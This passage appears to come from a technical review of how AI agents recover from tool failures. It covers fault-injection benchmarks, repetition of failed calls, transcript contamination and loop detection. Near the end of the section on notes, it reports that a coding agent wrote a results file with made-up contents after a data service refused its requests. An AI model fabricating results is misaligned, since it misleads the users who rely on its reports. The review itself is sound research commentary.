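Repeating a call can be right when an agent is polling, such as when it starts a two-hour simulation and checks every few minutes whether it has finished. "Still running" is a correct answer, not a failure, and the chance of a different answer usually grows with time, so the retry formula doesn't apply. In *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work* (2026), agents commonly checked a job's status twice to confirm that it had moved from "pending" to "run". Loop detectors can mistake such calls for futile repetition.

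Polling can still be wasteful. *The Agent Board* (2026) simulated an agent waiting for a remote job. Ordinary polling used 273 tokens for a ten-minute job and 152,025 for a 24-hour one, about 557 times as many for a wait 144 times as long. Token use grows faster than the wait because each check lengthens the transcript that the model processes at the next one. When the model received only the current status, the 24-hour wait took 11,881 tokens. A system that wakes the agent when the job ends used roughly 920 tokens for any duration, more than ordinary polling used for the ten-minute job.

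Developers can also have the harness or a tool do the waiting instead of the model. The Tasks extension to MCP, which the Agentic AI Foundation dates to the July 2026 version of the standard, lets a tool return a task handle. The client, here the harness, then polls for the result, as Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes. For web pages, *SentinelBench* (2026) gives agents a tool called `wait_for`, which takes a condition and a time limit. It watches the page, adjusts how often it consults a model about changes, and makes one last check when time runs out. A time limit matters for any kind of polling, because a job that crashes without updating its status will show as "still running" indefinitely.

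## Tests that break a tool and watch for a new route

When a service has shut down for good, waiting doesn't help, so the agent has to find another way to the goal or report that there isn't one. An ordinary success rate is a poor measure of this ability, because the tools in most benchmarks work and the agent has nothing to recover from. Adding random faults doesn't solve this. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that retries everything looks robust whenever the fault happens to clear by the next call, while an agent that responds sensibly can still fail because the fault persists.

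### What a controlled test needs

Researchers break an agent's tools on purpose to measure how well it recovers, a method engineers call fault injection. They need to know what the fault is, where it occurs, and which ways around it are valid, and they need a comparison run without the fault.

Placing the fault is hard because an agent may never call the broken tool. In Loud/Quiet, the benchmark behind *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan tied two of the four faults to a particular tool. Those two took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials, and Kraishan had to exclude the other trials from the analysis.

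Researchers can't tell an agent that missed a route around a fault from one that had none unless they know which routes exist. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) used people to check for such routes. In sampled cases where a tool result had lost part of its evidence, people recovered at least a partial answer 68.3% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the best model. Many of the model's failures were therefore avoidable, though perhaps a third of the cases had no solution that a person could find.

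The comparison run matters because agents also fail, or vary, when every tool works. In Loud/Quiet, a run counts as recovered if it leaves the simulated environment in the same state as the same model's fault-free run. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, and runs with a timeout matched 59.6% of the time. That difference of less than four points could be chance, but measured against an expected 100%, the timeout would have seemed to cause a 40-point loss. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

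### How ToolMaze works

Zhu, Ma and colleagues designed ToolMaze around these requirements in *When Tools Fail* (2026). It has 270 simulated tools, modelled on real services in areas such as travel, finance and shopping. The tools look up their replies in fixed tables. ToolMaze also defines 126 groups of interchangeable tools or tool sequences.

They built each task backwards. A language model first assembled a chain of tool calls, and software listed every valid route through it. A model then wrote the user's request. A second model tried to work out the chain from the request alone, and the researchers kept the task only if the two chains matched. This produced 400 base tasks, 100 at each of four levels.

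| Level | Choice of routes | Average calls | Average valid routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | None | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | One step has a substitute | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | A sequence of tools has another sequence as its substitute | 6.7 | 2 |
| C4 | Several such choices in one task | 11.0 | 6 |

Each task comes in a fault-free version and four faulty ones, for 2,000 test cases in total. The faults are either explicit (an error message) or implicit (a silent failure), and either transient (affecting only the first call to a tool) or permanent (affecting every call to it). An explicit transient fault might be a 503 error, and an explicit permanent one a 410, which means the resource no longer exists. Implicit faults return well-formed but nonsensical results, such as a negative price or a confirmed booking without a booking number.

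ToolMaze breaks whichever tool the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid the fault by luck. If the test always broke the same tool, an agent that picked a substitute would never meet the fault. ToolMaze leaves the substitutes working, and at levels C2 to C4 there is always a way around the fault.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models under two prompts, with up to 25 steps per run. The standard prompt doesn't mention failures. The failure-aware prompt warns that tools may fail or return unexpected data, says that other combinations of tools may work, and tells the agent to stop and report if no approach works.

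### Recovery rate and recovery cost

The recovery rate covers only runs in which the agent met the fault:

recovery rate = runs with a valid recovery ÷ runs that met the fault

A valid recovery can be a retry that clears a transient fault, a switch to another route, or a decision to stop when no route is left. The agent gets credit even if it later fails the task for another reason.

Recovery cost measures wasted effort. Let c be the number of calls the agent makes from the first faulty reply to the end, and c* the smallest number that would have been enough. Let s be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Then

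cost = 1 − s × c* ÷ max(c, c*)

Suppose a user wants a share price converted to euros, saved in a spreadsheet and emailed to a colleague, and the price tool returns a 410 error. The best recovery takes four calls: a second price service, the conversion, the spreadsheet and the email. The agent instead calls the failed tool five more times, looks up company news the user didn't request, and then makes those four calls. That is ten calls in total, so its cost score is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. If the agent had never sent the email, the score would have been 1. This run still counts as a full success under the recovery rate, because the agent eventually switched to a working service.

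The formula's penalty depends on the length of the task. If the best recovery had taken 12 calls, the penalty for the same six wasted calls would have been only 0.33. The penalty is also the same for six blind repeats as for six careful checks.

Zhu and colleagues' method of averaging the cost is a bigger problem. They divide by all runs, including those that never reach the fault, which add zero. If 20 of 100 runs break down before the fault and the other 80 all fail after it, the average cost is 0.8 rather than 1. Because an agent can look more efficient by failing early, the recovery rate is safer for comparing models.

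### What nine models did

With the failure-aware prompt, the average recovery rates were as follows. (The implicit rates come from the published gaps.)

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| **Implicit** | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The gap between explicit and implicit faults averages about 37 points, which fits the earlier evidence that agents often don't notice silent failures. But the top row is better evidence of whether agents can find a new route. An explicit transient fault clears after one repeat, so an agent that simply retries will recover. When repeating the call doesn't work, the recovery rate falls by more than half, even though the agent sees an error message.

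Results were best at C2, where a ready substitute existed, and worse when there was none or when the agent had to replace a whole sequence.

These averages combine two different abilities, stopping when a task can't be completed and finding another route when it can. Under explicit permanent faults, GPT-5.5 recovered about 44% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 39%. On C1 tasks, where the only right response is to stop, GPT-5.5 recovered 85.7% of the time and Sonnet 25.8%. On C3 tasks, where the agent has to find another sequence of tools, GPT-5.5 recovered 5.2% of the time and Sonnet 35.0%. Someone choosing between them would want to know whether failures in their own system typically have a workaround. Woo and colleagues, who reran part of ToolMaze, caution that a pass under a permanent fault there means that the model stopped, not that it completed the task.

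The prompt accounts for much of this. Without the warning, GPT-5.5 recovered on only about 19% of those C1 tasks and 11.1% of the C3 tasks. The instruction to stop when nothing works seems to have made it much better at stopping and, if anything, slightly worse at looking for another route.

The warning also helped some models with silent faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recovery rate on implicit transient faults rose from 8.1% to 55.0%, but MiniMax-M2.7's fell from 11.4% to 9.9%. In the studies by Kraishan and by Kaynar and colleagues, telling agents to be careful had barely helped. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhu and colleagues asked for corrupted values that a reader could recognise by common sense. A negative price, for example, is much easier to spot than a total that is 20% too high.

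However, they used the failure-aware prompt only in runs with a fault, so the results don't show how often a warned agent would reject good data or abandon a task that was going well. A company would need to know this before adding the warning to every run.

### Model size and newer models

Zhu and colleagues also plotted results against size for the six open-weight models. For every tenfold increase in parameters, completion of fault-free tasks rose by 17.85 percentage points, 3.66 times as much as the recovery rate, which rose by 4.88 points. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that scaling alone does not produce.

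It may be, but six models are very little evidence. Three of the six are Qwen models with 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters, and all three completed about 42% of the fault-free tasks. The upward slope therefore comes from differences between developers, whose training data and methods also differ. The recovery rate includes silent faults on which most of these models scored under 20%, which may also have left less room for differences to show. A convincing test would need many sizes of one model, trained in the same way.

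Later reruns tested some newer models. Panthi and Abdelfattah used DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 models for their experiment on ToolMaze's hard silent faults. The models rarely succeeded without added messages, but they ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have lowered the scores. Dip and colleagues ran seven open models on ToolMaze but tested GPT-5.6 only on their own counting tasks. None of these reruns includes the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so ToolMaze's absolute scores may well understate what the best agents can do at the end of 2026.

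### What other benchmarks count as recovery

Recovery rates from different benchmarks often can't be compared. Loud/Quiet and Bench2Robust run whole tasks, as ToolMaze does. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) and *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead give the model a partly completed task that may already contain an error and score how it continues.

| Benchmark | What counts as recovery | What the score can miss |
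|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze | A retry that works, another route, or stopping when none is left | Whether the agent understood the fault |
| Loud/Quiet | The same final state as in a fault-free run | A wrong figure in the agent's report |
| Bench2Robust | Completing the task | A correct decision to stop |
| ParaRecover | A sound diagnosis and an economical new plan | A good fix with no written diagnosis |
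| CriticTool | The expected next action | A sensible action that differs from the expected one |

Agents in Loud/Quiet often missed silent corruptions, yet their recovery rate was about the same as in runs without a fault. The way the paper measures recovery explains this. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and repeats it to the user, nothing in the environment changes, so the run can count as recovered.

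Kraishan also counted repeated calls to the same tool after a fault. Depending on the fault, 12.5% to 22.2% of trials had at least three such calls in a row. Most of these calls had different arguments, and at most 1.8% of trials had three identical calls in a row. Some tasks need several calls to one tool, such as sending messages to three people, and Kraishan didn't calculate the same figure for fault-free trials, so 22.2% shouldn't be read as a rate of futile looping.

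Bench2Robust controls which response can work. In one scenario, the original tool remains usable and retrying can succeed. In another, one route is blocked for the whole run and the agent has to switch. In the last, every route is blocked and the agent should escalate to a person. Chen and colleagues used the last scenario only in training, because the benchmarks they built on give no credit for stopping.

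Their broader test added random faults to ten sets of tasks. Performance fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points, though some of the small drops could be noise. By default, each call had a 40% chance of failing, up to a limit on failures per run. Most real services fail far less often. A 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate on retail tasks was 21.6% at that setting and 53.2% when the chance of failure was 5%.

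Chen and colleagues then gave this model notes on which tools could replace which, when to retry or escalate, and how often each kind of error had cleared in the past. Its pass rate rose from 20.1% to 36.9% without any retraining. In a separate breakdown, the rules and the list of substitutes added 10.5 points by themselves, while the error statistics added only 1.7. Panthi and Abdelfattah's messages also worked only when they listed other tools. It seems agents often fail to switch because they don't think of the alternative, a problem developers can easily fix when they know the alternatives in advance.

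ParaRecover shows that a high success rate can hide flaws in how a model recovers from errors. It contains 10,626 cases with 14 types of error, in tasks where several tool calls can run in parallel. Models completed roughly 89% to 95% of the cases, but none averaged 70 out of 100 on a rubric for the structure of its plan, its diagnosis and its replanning. GPT-5.2 scored 81.8 for diagnosis on the easier cases and only 41.2 for replanning, so it often diagnosed the error correctly but still wrote a wasteful or incomplete new plan. Guan and colleagues broke down the results by error type for two models, and both got their lowest diagnosis scores on redundant calls, which produce no error message.

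A language model did most of this grading, and its marks matched a human's exactly about 81% of the time. The low scores may also come partly from the rubric's demand for written evidence, since an agent that makes the right repair without explaining it loses marks.

CriticTool is mainly of historical interest because it tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. It scores a retry by whether the model repeats the failed call. GPT-4o repeated the call for 21.0% of environment errors and Llama 3.1 70B for 63.1%. But Huang and colleagues count missing permissions as environment errors along with timeouts, so GPT-4o may have been right not to retry some of the calls.

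### Credit without diagnosis

A very simple program could do well on ToolMaze's explicit faults without reading the error messages. It would repeat a failed call once, switch to a substitute if the call failed again, and stop if there was no substitute. A transient fault in ToolMaze always clears on retry (p = 1 in the retry formula), so one retry shows whether a fault is transient or permanent. The program would waste one call on each permanent fault, a penalty of 0.2 when the best recovery takes four calls.

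Dip and colleagues also tested an even cruder harness on the silent faults. It sent every call twice and gave the agent only the second reply, without diagnosing anything. On one-time silent faults this reached 60.4% task success, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard, which checks the results. But it also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, which would be disastrous in a real service, and on their own tasks with persistent faults it left 74.4% of answers wrong.

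So a good score on transient faults is weak evidence of genuine correction. Permanent faults are a better test, although the simple program would pass many of those too. A stronger test would check whether an agent's first move changes when only the error changes. ToolMaze already has a transient and a permanent version of every task, but the recovery rate doesn't measure whether the agent's first move differs between them.

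Switching tools is often harder in real use than in simulation. In ToolMaze the substitute always works, but two real price services may depend on the same data feed and fail together. Real substitutes can also differ in cost, coverage or permissions, and the agent then has to decide whether the user would accept the change.

Scores also depend on the harness. Woo and colleagues kept the models unchanged and turned on their software's explanatory notes, which give advice on whether to retry, change the call or stop. ToolMaze success on explicit faults rose by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. On explicit transient faults, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 3% to 43%. The same notes made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet.

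## Why agents repeat a call that has just failed

A language model chooses an agent's next action by continuing the transcript. After a failure, the transcript contains the failed call word for word, and models tend to repeat recent text in their context. This makes the same call more likely, even though the error message gives the agent a reason to do something else. Whether the agent repeats the call depends on the model and on how the harness presents the failure.

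### Corrective gain

*Feedback That Backfires* measures the net effect of the two influences. Let C be the transcript before the call, a the call that will fail, and o the error message that follows. The corrective gain is the fall in the log-probability of the failed call once the transcript contains its failure:

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o)

Suppose a model would write the call with a probability of 20% before the failure and 0.1% after it. The gain is ln 0.2 − ln 0.001 = 5.3, which means that recording the failure has made a repeat less likely. If the probability instead rises from 0.1% to 20%, the gain is −5.3, and recording the failure has made a repeat more likely.

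The study tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools. Each test took a correct call and broke it in a known way, such as leaving out an argument or writing a date in the wrong format, so repeating the call was never right. The gain was negative for all six and averaged −17.38, or about −1.03 per token, which makes each token of the failed call 2.8 times as likely as before.

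The study also compared the failed call with three alternatives, the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. This share is not the chance that the agent writes the call next, since it leaves out everything else the agent could write. After the failure, the share ranged from 0.25 to 0.88 across the models. Under greedy decoding, where a model always chooses the most likely token, the models would have written the failed call verbatim in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

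### The text of the call and the news that it failed

A failure record adds the text of the call to the transcript, and it also marks that call as failed. To separate the two effects, the study replaced the error message with a neutral reply, n, which acknowledged the call but didn't indicate whether it had worked. That gives two differences:

effect of the text = log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)

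effect of the error = log P(a | C, a, o) − log P(a | C, a, n)

The contributions of the call's text and the error add up to −G. For the largest of the six models, the text contributed 11.67 and the error 2.24, for a total of 13.91. If the model made good use of the error, the error's contribution would be negative and large enough to outweigh the text's. It was positive, perhaps because an error message has to name the tool and the argument again. Across the six models, the text of the call accounted for 83% of the effect.

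Errors had some effect on the models. In a second test, three of them had to repair short programs, and Python's error messages pushed them slightly away from the program that had failed. But for one model this push measured only 0.67, while the program's text pushed the model toward it by 71.

Cutting the error message to a bare category, adding a hint about the right argument, and instructing the agent not to repeat failed calls all made no measurable difference to how often it repeated them. This would be expected if the text of the failed call causes most of the repetition. Quoting the failed call in the error message made a repeat slightly more likely, and a second failure of the same call made it much more likely.

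Removing the failed call's text worked better. When the harness replaced the call with a short description, such as that an attempt to create a calendar event had failed because of a badly formatted argument, 76% of the effect disappeared. A bare marker that an attempt had failed, with no diagnosis, did at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the text and not from the explanation. The explanation may still affect what the agent writes instead.

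### Larger models

*Feedback That Backfires* does not establish that frontier models behave this way. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model, and a line fitted to all six models puts the effect at zero at 37.6 billion parameters. But that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out, and the paper warns against relying on it.

Woo and colleagues calculated the corrective gain for models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on their own test cases. The average gain was positive, at +0.45 per token for the smaller group of models and +0.52 for the larger one, but in about 12% of cases the failure record made the failed call more likely. The calculation was exploratory and the tasks differ from those of the earlier study, so the two results don't show at what model size the gain changes sign. They do suggest that copying is mainly a problem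 in very small models and occurs only occasionally in larger ones.

A positive gain isn't always good, though, because a third of these cases were transient errors, after which the agent should have repeated the call.

### How a failed attempt contaminates the next

So far the question has been whether an agent repeats one call. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, considers an agent that fails a whole task and tries again with the failed attempt still in its transcript. In this "context-contaminated restart model", an attempt consists of T calls, all of which have to succeed. Each call fails with probability ε₀ in a clean transcript and with a higher probability ε₁ after any failed attempt. A clean attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ and a contaminated one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. The chance of success within K attempts is

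p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

The first term is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. The second is the chance that it fails but at least one of the K − 1 contaminated retries succeeds.

If an agent makes three calls per attempt, with an error rate per call of 0.1 in a clean transcript and 0.71 after a failure, its first attempt succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, but each retry succeeds with probability 0.29³ = 0.024. The chance of success within three attempts is about 0.74. If all three attempts were independent and clean, it would be 1 − 0.271³ = 0.98. The earlier failures in the transcript therefore reduce what the two retries add from 25 percentage points to about one.

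The high error rate in this example is based on the ratio that Yang estimated from the coding agent Verdent. On SWE-bench Verified, Verdent solved 76.1% of the issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang chose p₁ to match the 81.2% exactly. With an assumed eight calls per attempt, this makes ε₁ 7.1 times ε₀.

One adjustable number can always match one observation, so the close fit is not evidence of contamination. Retries also gain little if the remaining issues are simply the hardest. Yang's data show how large that effect can be. USEagent, another coding agent, began every attempt afresh, so its transcript contained no earlier failures. It solved 33.2% of its issues at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, but would have been expected to solve 86.7% within five if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.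 That gap is more than twice Verdent's.

Experiments that change the transcript while keeping the task the same give better evidence. In İşcan's experiments, small code models did worse when they saw their own failed program than when they started afresh, unless they also received facts from the test run. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports a similar effect in reasoning models. One of its tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. After seeing a failed solution, models wrote new ones with a similar structure. Labelling the old solution as incorrect generally didn't remove the bias. Frontier models also got worse, but less so than small open models.

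*Pigeonholing* (2026) gave seven open models difficult multiple-choice science questions along with wrong answers from the user or from earlier in the conversation. When the models answered incorrectly, they chose one of those wrong answers more than 75% of the time. With four options and one earlier mistake, choosing at random among the wrong options would repeat the mistake about 33% of the time.

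Reasoning may protect against some of this. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more mistakes on a long task after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and this happened with larger models too. But the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. Since many current agents run on reasoning models, contamination may affect them much less than Yang's example suggests.

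### Clearing the failure or keeping it

Yang recommends clearing the transcript before every retry. This always helps in the model, where a failed attempt does harm and teaches the agent nothing. Real failures often teach the agent something, such as the correct name of an argument. Woo and colleagues cite the opposite advice from Ji, who argued in a 2025 post about building the agent Manus that failed actions should stay in the transcript so that the agent can see what didn't work.

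*Feedback That Backfires* compared several options by letting a half-billion-parameter model work freely on 24 office tasks, with six steps per task.

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Keeps both and adds an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
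| Replaces the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps both but blocks the exact text of the failed call | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Deletes the call and the error | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Clearing the failure from the transcript led to by far the most repetition. The model used greedy decoding, so when the harness restored the transcript from before the failure, the model wrote the same call again. This result is compatible with Yang's formula, which treats each clean retry as a new draw and so requires some randomness in the agent's choices. A clean restart can help an agent that samples its actions, as restarts did for Shen and colleagues' agents when they had gone wrong, but not one that would make the same choice every time.

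Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. The instruction not to repeat raised the success rate without clearly reducing repeats, for reasons the study could not identify. The model also had more basic problems. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose where the harness expected a call.

In one run, blocking a failed call did not stop the model from repeating its mistake. The model was trying to write a converted distance to a file, and its call contained an expression that the tool could not parse. When that exact call was blocked, the model kept the faulty expression and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. A check for identical calls would have found almost no repetition, although every new call was bound to fail for the same reason as the first.

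### Putting the same advice in a different place

Woo and colleagues tested a third option, describing the failure in a new turn of the conversation. Their study covers 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the first experiment, with eight of these models, they either left the error in the tool's result or replaced the failed call with a note in the user's message that quoted the call and the error. Either version could include one sentence of advice. After a transient error, for example, the advice was that the failure was temporary and the same call should succeed.

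This table gives the share of transient errors after which each model correctly repeated the call.

| Model | Error in tool result | Error in tool result, with advice | Note instead of failed call, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 78% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 55% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33% | 100% | 100% |
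| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The last two columns contain the same advice, so comparing them shows whether a model acts on the advice, not whether it can diagnose a fault. Qwen3-8B followed the advice in 8% of cases when it appeared in the tool's result and in every case when it appeared in the user's message. The newer Qwen models followed it almost equally well in either place.

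When the failed call was removed from the transcript and the note gave no advice, all eight models repeated the call after at least 92% of transient errors. But Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B stopped after only 30% and 60% of unrecoverable errors, whereas they had always stopped when the error was in the tool's result. Removing the failed call seems mostly to have made these models more likely to call a tool, whether or not a call made sense.

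Advice fixed this for the Qwen models, but Llama-3.1-8B did not follow it. Llama did stop in 59 of 60 cases when a new user message came after the failed call. A second experiment therefore kept the failed call and added a new user message after it, containing the note and its advice.

The note's placement made a large difference for two Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors without any note, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the note followed the call in a new turn. Llama-3.1-8B never stopped when the note replaced the call, but stopped 98% of the time when the note followed it. Placement hardly mattered for the other 11 models, including Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 percentage points worse when the failed call stayed.

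The researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions. Without a note, Qwen3.6-27B chose a correct next action about 23% of the time. A note in place of the failed call raised this to 45.6%, and a note after it to 57.8%. The same changes raised Qwen3.6-35B's rate from about 21% to 51.1% and 55.6%, respectively. Adding a note made far more difference than the choice between clearing and keeping the failed call. Qwen3.6-27B's 12-point gain from keeping the call is uncertain, because a stricter scoring rule shrinks it to 6.7 points, which could be chance.

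### What the notes changed on ToolMaze

The ToolMaze gains described in the previous section came from notes that followed the failed call. The smaller models gained almost entirely on transient faults, where success rose from 2.7% to 28.3%, and from 0% to 31% for Qwen2.5-7B. These models had been repeating calls too rarely. Llama-3.3-70B gained most on permanent faults, where the share of runs in which it stopped correctly rose from 28% to 48%.

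The software attached the right advice to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and gave none for most of the rest. A version given the exact type of every fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. Identifying the fault therefore mattered at least as much as where the harness put the message.

In a small test with a real coding agent, the notes did reduce futile calls. A data service refused every request with a 403 error because the agent had no token. With the notes, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it averaged 7.7 requests per run with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with Qwen3-32B. It also wrote a results file in 33% of those runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B, and it must have made up the contents.

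The two studies suggest that a harness should probably hide the text of a failed call from a very small model. With a larger model, it can usually keep the call, add a new turn explaining the failure, and include advice if it knows the kind of fault. Developers shouldn't assume that the same note will work for both, because Woo and colleagues' note quotes the failed call a second time, and doing that made matters worse for the very small models in *Feedback That Backfires*.

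### Noisier observations and fewer loops

An agent can also get stuck because nothing around it changes. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave agents a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which block others. The agent has 20 moves to work out the order and free the target part. If it pushes a blocked part, the box looks the same, so the agent faces almost the same situation and may well make the same choice.

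In a simulated version, Zenkri and Brock sometimes told the agent the opposite of what its move had done. GPT-4o solved 23.3% of the puzzles when every report was true. Its success rate peaked at about 66% when 40% of the reports were false, and fell when more of them were false. At 40%, relying on the reports was only slightly better than guessing whether the part had moved.

The likely reason is that false reports broke up loops. With accurate reports, about 80% of trials contained a sequence of three or more moves that the agent later repeated. That share was roughly a quarter lower at the best noise level. Across noise levels, more loops were associated with less success (correlation −0.69), but this doesn't prove that fewer loops caused the improvement. There were also only 30 trials per noise level, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

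Results from the physical version hint at the same conclusion, but more weakly. OpenAI's o1 solved eight of ten trials with ordinary camera images and eight of ten with an exact description of the box. It reached that success rate after 11 moves with the images and 15 with the description, even though it often misjudged the result of a move from the images.

The experiment doesn't show that agents need false information. An agent that escapes a loop because of a false report is more likely to succeed, but it has learned nothing about the fault, so the escape isn't a genuine correction. The experiment is more useful as a warning about benchmarks. If an agent's success rate nearly triples when its observations get worse, the original score mostly measured its tendency to get stuck.

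### When progress is harder than going round again

Loops also occur when a model reasons without tools. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school maths contest. An answer counted as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%. Another small model, trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for the larger model. Most of the models looped more on harder problems.

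If the smaller model had learned perfectly from its teacher, it would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in what models fail to learn. For example, at some point in a proof, the training texts might take the right next step 70% of the time and go back to the beginning 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn, but the right step differs from problem to problem. A model that can't tell which of five possible steps is right will split the 70% among them, giving each 14%. Going back is then the most likely action at 30%, so a model that always takes the most likely action will go back, reach the same point and go back again.

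If the training texts go back with probability p and the model can't distinguish between the n other possible steps, it gives each of them probability (1 − p)/n. Greedy decoding then goes back whenever p > (1 − p)/n.

Pipis and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by training a small model to navigate simple graphs with five branches. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. On graphs with shorter branches, where the right choice was easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

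Choosing tokens more randomly reduced looping but did not give the model the knowledge it lacked. In one version of the graph task, its routes were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore call randomness a stopgap.

Researchers found a second cause of repetition that doesn't depend on difficulty. When all five branches at a junction were equally good first choices, the trained model still slightly preferred some of them. On consecutive visits to the same junction, its top choice was the same 80% of the time. Its second choice stayed the same 60% of the time, even though the model never took it, so copying its own past actions can't be the whole explanation. In one real maths answer, a model reached a contradiction, started again, made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several times. Clearing an agent's transcript can therefore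 fail to stop the repetition, because it doesn't change the model's preferences.

These experiments concern reasoning text and artificial graphs, so applying them to tool calls is partly guesswork. But repeating a call is easy and leads back to the same point, while finding another route is hard. This would help explain why agents in Panthi and Abdelfattah's tests recovered more often when a message listed other tools, since the list made another route easy to find.

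Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, describe how a model falls into a loop. The model reaches an impasse but doesn't stop, and it begins more sentences with "But" or "Wait". It restates the same ideas in different words, then repeats itself verbatim. The repeated text then attracts most of the model's attention, which keeps the loop going.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The difference may come from comparing models across families. On 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters looped in 62%, 56% and 50% of cases, respectively. Three Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters all looped in roughly 30%. The rate was about 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, and neither model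 looped on the AIME problems in the same study.

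## Finding repetition in the record of a run

A program can search a trajectory for repetition, though the trajectory rarely shows why the agent repeated itself. The simplest detectors compare calls. Others compare results, the state of the environment, the agent's reasoning or the variety of its choices. Each kind makes different mistakes, which are easiest to see when all of them run on the same example.

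### A ten-step trace

Suppose a user asks an agent to add March revenue to a sales report, which shows amounts in euros. The figures are in a file called totals.csv, and an export job is updating that file when the agent starts. (The whole trace is invented.)

| Step | Reasoning | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need March revenue from the totals file | Search totals.csv for "March revenue" | No match, file ends in February |
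| 2 | Perhaps the file calls it income | Search totals.csv for "March income" | No match, file ends in February |
| 3 | The export may add March, so I will check it | Get export status | Running |
| 4 | The export is still running, so I will check again | Get export status | Running |
| 5 | The export is still running, so I will check again | Get export status | Finished |
| 6 | The export has finished, so I will search again | Search totals.csv for "March revenue" | €48,200 |
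| 7 | The total looks wrong, so the currency should be dollars | Set currency to dollars | Saved at 10:41:07 |
| 8 | The total looks wrong, so the currency should be euros | Set currency to euros | Saved at 10:41:15 |
| 9 | The total looks wrong, so the currency should be dollars | Set currency to dollars | Saved at 10:41:22 |
| 10 | The total looks wrong, so the currency should be euros | Set currency to euros | Saved at 10:41:30 |

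Step 2 was futile, because the agent already knew the file ended in February. Steps 3 to 5 are a legitimate poll. Step 6 repeats step 1 word for word, but the file has changed and the search now works. Trying dollars once and going back may have been reasonable, but steps 9 and 10 only repeat that experiment. An ideal detector would flag steps 2, 9 and 10.

### Matching calls and results

The simplest rule flags every call that repeats the tool and arguments of an earlier call. It catches steps 9 and 10, but it also flags two of the status checks and the useful search at step 6.

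A stricter rule requires an unbroken run of identical calls. The *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, set the threshold at three. The agents in its cybersecurity tests were two open models, labelled E and F, which attempted hacking puzzles ten times each. Model E made at least three identical calls in a row in 28.9% of its attempts, and Model F in 12.4%.

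In the exercise, such a run counts as a sign that the agent can't learn from feedback. The rule can't establish this because it doesn't take the results into account. In the published example, an agent entered the command "HEAD NORTH" three times. If that was a move in a text game, the three commands could have taken the agent through three different rooms.

Model E also solved more puzzles than Model F, even though it repeated itself more. Model F may have repeated itself less partly because it gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, compared with under 10% for Model E. A run that ends early has fewer chances to contain a repeat.

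On the invented trace, the three-in-a-row rule flags only the poll.

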